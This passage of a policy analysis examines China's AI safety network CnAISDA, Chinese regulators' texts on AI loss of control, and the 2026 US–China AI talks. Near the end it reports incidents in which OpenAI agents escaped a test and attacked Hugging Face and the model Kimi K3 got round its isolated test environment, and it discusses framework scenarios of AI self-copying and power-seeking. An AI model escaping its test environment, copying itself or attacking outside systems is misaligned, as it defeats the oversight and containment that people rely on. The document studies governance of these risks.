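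Not all founders want less regulation. Zhang Peng of Zhipu, for example, signed the red lines in Beijing. But Baidu's lobbying in 2023 shows what a company is likely to ask for when a rule threatens its product. Velikhov faced a similar problem in July 1985, when the Soviet arms industry had a detailed missile defence plan to present to Gorbachev and the scientists had no full alternative.

Access has also brought Chinese companies more supervision. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that provincial officials now screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's management, and that some employees have handed in their passports because they may know state secrets. The authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The people whose technical knowledge the leaders most want may therefore find it hardest to meet foreign scientists.

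## China's AI safety network and the US–China talks of 2026

The Chinese authorities have told leading AI researchers to avoid the United States, but they have also let the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a group of scientists and policy scholars, speak to foreigners on China's behalf. CnAISDA appeared in February 2025, and its experts include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Official Chinese documents now include the scientists' concern about loss of control, and in November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that AI must always stay under human control. So far this concern has led to few duties for Chinese developers, and the leadership has shown no interest in slowing AI down.

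### How CnAISDA came about

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that some of China's leading AI experts soon wanted a Chinese one. The idea came up in public in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by the US-based scientist Max Tegmark.

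That month Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In September he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to CnAISDA's current Chinese name. Other groups were also competing to become China's AI safety institute. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent the national institute, but the government announced nothing for months.

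CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so China did not have to choose just one. Canada, France and India had also adopted this arrangement. CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which has little connection to AI. It is under the industry ministry and supports trade associations, including the one for semiconductors. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or represent the interests of industrial development among members concerned about safety.

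The launch took place alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, at an event that Xue's institute at Tsinghua helped to host. MIRI dates the founding to June 2025, but that is when Singer and colleagues published their study. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who led the dialogue on military AI, announced the network in Paris and wrote a newspaper article presenting it as the equivalent of the foreign institutes, though she does not appear on its website.

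Foreign influence is easier to trace in the creation of CnAISDA than in any phrase from a leader's speech. Chinese experts saw the British and American AI safety institutes, said publicly that they wanted a Chinese one, and competed to provide it, and the state let a version go ahead. Zhu Guangya did something similar in 1991 when he set up a permanent Chinese counterpart to the American scientists' committee on arms control. But Zhu's group included the men who designed China's warheads, whereas CnAISDA brings together universities and research institutes and does not include companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which build many of China's strongest models.

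### "Government support"

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support" but did not say which part of the government supported it. Singer and colleagues find the claim credible, though they could not determine how the network is related to the government. They think the sponsor may have been the state planning agency. Outsiders could judge the network's prospects much better if they knew the sponsor. The Cyberspace Administration writes binding rules for AI companies, so its backing would put the scientists close to officials who could act on their advice. The planning agency is more concerned with growth.

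In June 2025 the network did not appear to have staff, research teams or a budget of its own. The British institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and the network's name seems to depend on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

These details fit a body meant mainly for foreign meetings. The British and American institutes test whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, but CnAISDA took on no such work. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed the network mainly to take part in the international discussion. In their view, this lack of testing suited the leadership because China could join without imposing requirements on developers it wanted to catch up with American ones.

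Three of the members test models separately. The Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy and the industry ministry's research academy have checked for dangers such as advice on making harmful chemicals, and for answers that the government thinks damage China's image. The quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. A developer whose model did badly would not have to act on the result merely because the institute belongs to CnAISDA.

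At the launch, the network handed out a document with six proposals. The network wanted the United Nations to be the centre of AI governance, the safety institutes to share what they learned, and countries to have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or running. It also asked scientists and governments to agree on red lines. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may threaten humanity, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning of such systems. A threshold commits someone to act once a test result passes a certain point, so Chinese officials who read the document in their own language saw a weaker request than the foreigners in Paris did.

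Four months after the launch, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's foreign engagement had not yet led to substantive safety policy in China. Its limited public record since then seems to show little change. In April 2026 its website still carried a general appeal for countries to pay attention to AI governance. That month Xue and Zeng joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI reports that Zeng said nobody has a practical way to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Xue complained that existing agreements between countries were fragmented. Both men were known for such views before the network existed.

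Chinese companies have gone further than the network, at least on paper. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published a domestic version of the Seoul safety commitments, and seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed it. Only three Chinese developers had joined the original. Singer and colleagues take this as evidence that a foreign idea spreads more easily once a country has made its own version. That seems right, but the commitments are voluntary, and a company can sign them for the publicity.

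### Loss of control in official documents

China first officially described a future loss of control over AI in September 2024, five months before CnAISDA appeared. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the description appeared in an AI safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework said nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control.

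The parts about self-copying and seeking power closely resemble the first two red lines that Yao, Xue and others had signed in Beijing six months earlier. The signatories had presented the red lines to senior officials, so the ideas could have reached the regulator in those six months.

Self-awareness, however, is not in the red lines. It appears in older Chinese work, such as Gao Wen's 2021 paper, which listed "consciousness" as a source of danger. Zeng had also said in March 2024 that many people expected a superintelligence to compete with humans for resources. The drafters could therefore have found everything they needed in Chinese discussions, some of which had drawn on foreign ones. CNA does not name the drafters, so although the resemblance shows that the regulator and the scientists shared a view of the danger, it does not show that any particular scientist supplied it.

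The Cyberspace Administration released an expanded version in September 2025, which added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before it gathered resources and sought power. If a model's abilities grow steadily, officials can test it every few months and intervene when the results become worrying, but a model whose abilities jump might pass one test and be beyond control by the next.

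The 2025 framework also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and referred to AI "breaking loose". CNA attributes the commentary to an expert it does not name. An expert therefore at least helped explain the framework to the public, which is a smaller role than helping to write it.

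Xi used similar language on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments had to keep refining their measures against loss of control. He also called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to always remain under human control. There is no record of a scientist contributing to this speech either.

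Xi's speechwriters could have assembled these sentences from earlier official texts. The references to monitoring, early warning and emergency response come from the Politburo's April 2025 study session, and the principle of preventing loss of control comes from the September 2025 framework. "Always under human control" goes back to the 2021 norms of Xue's committee. That phrase is the best evidence that an expert contributed to what Xi said, though the committee may only have put into plainer words something the leaders already wanted.

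Diplomats were also speaking this way before the scientists held their first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. At a UN Security Council meeting on AI that July, Zeng warned of human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the same meeting that the technology must not become a runaway horse and that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. Zhang had presumably cleared his speech with Beijing beforehand, so Zeng cannot have persuaded him at the meeting.

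### What developers must do

The frameworks describe risks and give guidance, and Xi's speech can lead officials to write rules. None of these texts prohibits a company from releasing anything, and the speech imposes no penalty on a developer who ignores it.

A May 2026 policy on AI agents comes closer to imposing a duty. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued the policy jointly and identified "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to CNA, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say.

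"Operational" loss of control is a narrower problem than the one the scientists describe. If a company asks an agent to tidy its files and the agent starts deleting customer records, an engineer who notices can stop the program and restore a backup, which is the kind of response the policy asks for. But if the agent had already copied itself to computers abroad, stopping the original and restoring the backup would not stop the copies. A developer could therefore meet the requirements on agents without being able to handle the scenario in the 2024 framework. Still, being able to notice and interrupt a misbehaving system would be useful in both cases.

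China is also drafting a mandatory national safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told CNA that it would be the first of its kind in the world. The standard could turn the scientists' concern into enforceable rules if it requires tests for deception or self-copying and lets a regulator hold back a model that fails. But it could also cover little more than data leaks and software faults.

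The Chinese state can delay products. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules on generative AI, which mainly concerned political content. Several important chatbots were released after the rules took effect that August. The episode supports Evangelista's point that a centralised state can act fast once its leaders want something, and suggests that China's lack of strict safety duties results more from choice than from a weak regulator.

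### The talks from May to November

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue* reported. The announcement did not include an agenda or a list of participants.

The first session took place between 20 and 23 September, during trade consultations in New York and Washington. Two days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments announced a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a further session in November. Their statements, set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial"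 and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American text does not limit the channel to systems that surpass people. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording and kept its own.

The incident channel has a precedent in the telephone and telegraph links between nuclear powers, but those governments owned their missiles and knew when one had gone astray. If a Chinese company's model escaped during a test and attacked a foreign server, the company might be the only one to know. It would have to tell a ministry, and the ministry would have to decide that the event was serious enough to report to Washington. The channel therefore depends on reporting duties inside each country.

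Chinese negotiators seem to have understood this. On 2 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV cited them on what they hoped to discuss next, having been short of time in September, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*. They wanted the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. Next would come rules for the channel, covering which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report. They also wanted other countries to have a voice.

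This is the closest the official talks have come to the scientists' agenda. The signatories of the red lines had admitted in 2024 that words like "unduly" needed tests to make them precise, and the negotiators were now asking nearly the same question. But anyone trying to write a reporting rule would soon face that question, with or without the red lines.

After the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors as possible subjects for the talks (Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The scientists who met in London that April had chosen much the same threats. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release (Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation,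 rivalry* (2026)).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against the dangers of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China had threatened to retaliate.

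A day later, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. This would extend the understanding of November 2024 well beyond nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes such an agreement.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways in a single sentence, first as covering "any military decisions" and then as only keeping AI from acting by itself in "major military actions", as quoted in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break the first version but probably not the second. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how it would check the other's compliance, according to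 TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Chinese and American experts had worked through that problem in Fu Ying's dialogue, but nobody has connected the dialogue to what was said in Shenzhen.

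The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That topic was still only a proposal half a year after the Beijing summit.

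### A trade negotiator at the table

He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade talks with the United States, led the Chinese side, and Bessent led the American side. According to a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the two men set up the AI dialogue within the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations. The ministry named no scientist or member of CnAISDA in the statement.

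In 2026 the Chinese government sent a trade negotiator, although China had a network whose purpose was to represent it abroad on AI safety. Scientists may still have helped him. He could have taken advisers to New York, or asked Xue's committee for a paper before he left, and the government would have had no reason to announce it. Soviet scientists had a much more visible role in talks. At Geneva in 1958, they led the Soviet delegation and a diplomat sat with them. Alexander Shchukin, who had discussed missile defence with Americans in 1967, joined the official Soviet delegation two years later.

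This choice has some advantages. He is a member of the Politburo and could report to Xi without going through the layers of bureaucracy that slowed Soviet academicians. He and Bessent also knew each other from the tariff talks and could start at once. The disadvantage is that AI is now discussed alongside tariffs, minerals and chips. Soviet leaders delayed the talks on missile defence by tying them to Vietnam, and either government could now delay the incident channel over a dispute about exports. The trade truce that the two sides extended in September runs only until January 2027.

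### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

A week before the September session, Chinese officials and newspapers had reacted angrily to a different proposal, a call by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk to moderate the development of the most advanced AI. CNA reports that the state newspaper *China Daily* called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared it to a club that writes its rules before inviting any guests. The state-run *Global Times* called it a Cold War playbook. Guo, of the foreign ministry, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

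The ministry used milder language than the editorials and did not mention a slowdown. Much of the anger was about who would set the terms. *China Daily* objected that a safety framework without China could not be global, and the Chinese scientists who sign joint statements would probably agree. Tse told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on how to frame and rank them.

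China had another reason to refuse, which better terms would not remove. If every developer slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Trump said that month that the United States led by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Soviet delegates faced a similar problem in 1964, and their government accepted limits on missile defence only after it had caught up in long-range missiles. China's leaders may take a similar view of AI, and throughout 2026 they pushed companies to use it in every industry.

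Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". A few days after the summit he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. A Chinese scientist who wanted restraint therefore could not tell China's leaders that the United States would reciprocate. In 1967 American scientists could at least tell Millionshchikov that their government wanted official talks on missiles.

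The state security minister, Chen Yixin, published his essay on AI on 13 September, the weekend before the foreign ministry's remarks. He put political security first among his six risks and left out loss of control. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) describes the essay as a warning about China's political, economic and social stability. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious threats to the computer systems that run China's essential services.

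Chen and the scientists could both support stronger defences for power grids and hospitals, but they would disagree about whether China should quickly build a better model of its own. China needs one if the danger comes from a foreign model in hostile hands, but building it would add to the danger if any sufficiently capable model is a threat.

### Incidents and security agencies

Singer and colleagues predicted in June 2025 that a major AI incident could quickly shift the leaders' attention from innovation to managing risk. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In August researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got round the isolated environment in which the British safety institute was testing it.

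Officials soon began to refer to events of this kind. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that get out of test environments and attack real systems. Negotiators also referred to models escaping in their notes for November. The agreement to report incidents was made two months after a famous one, which probably influenced it more than any joint statement did. The agreement is also useful to China if its security officials believe that American models are more dangerous than Chinese ones, because it obliges Washington to report an escape.

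The incidents cannot explain the two frameworks or the policy on agents, which all came before the attack on Hugging Face. Xi's speech in Shanghai in effect came before it too, because OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, three days after he spoke, according to its technical report published that August. Expert opinion is the likelier source for the texts of that period, and officials could have encountered it in the red lines, in Chinese research or in the foreign press. The scientists helped make that opinion respectable in China, though it is impossible to say how much of it the regulator took from them.

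The security agencies also have different aims. The Cyberspace Administration exists largely to control what people read, yet it supervised the official texts that come closest to Yao's warnings. Chen's ministry works against espionage and subversion, and his essay reflects that work. The two agencies can agree on monitoring and early warning as long as nobody specifies what officials should monitor.

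The incidents have also strengthened the case against restrictions. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to investigate the July attack because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work. Fu Ying had argued in her article on CnAISDA that open models make problems easier to find, a point on which she had disagreed with Yoshua Bengio. The attack supported her argument, but Kimi K3's escape a month later supported Bengio's, since users can modify a downloaded model with hardly any oversight.

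If the two governments try to define serious loss of control, He Lifeng will need someone who knows how models behave in tests. In China, that expertise lies partly with the companies and partly with three members of CnAISDA: the Shanghai laboratory, the Beijing Academy and the industry ministry's research academy. The United States has put the Beijing Academy on a trade-restriction list, which could make it harder for American officials to work with its staff.
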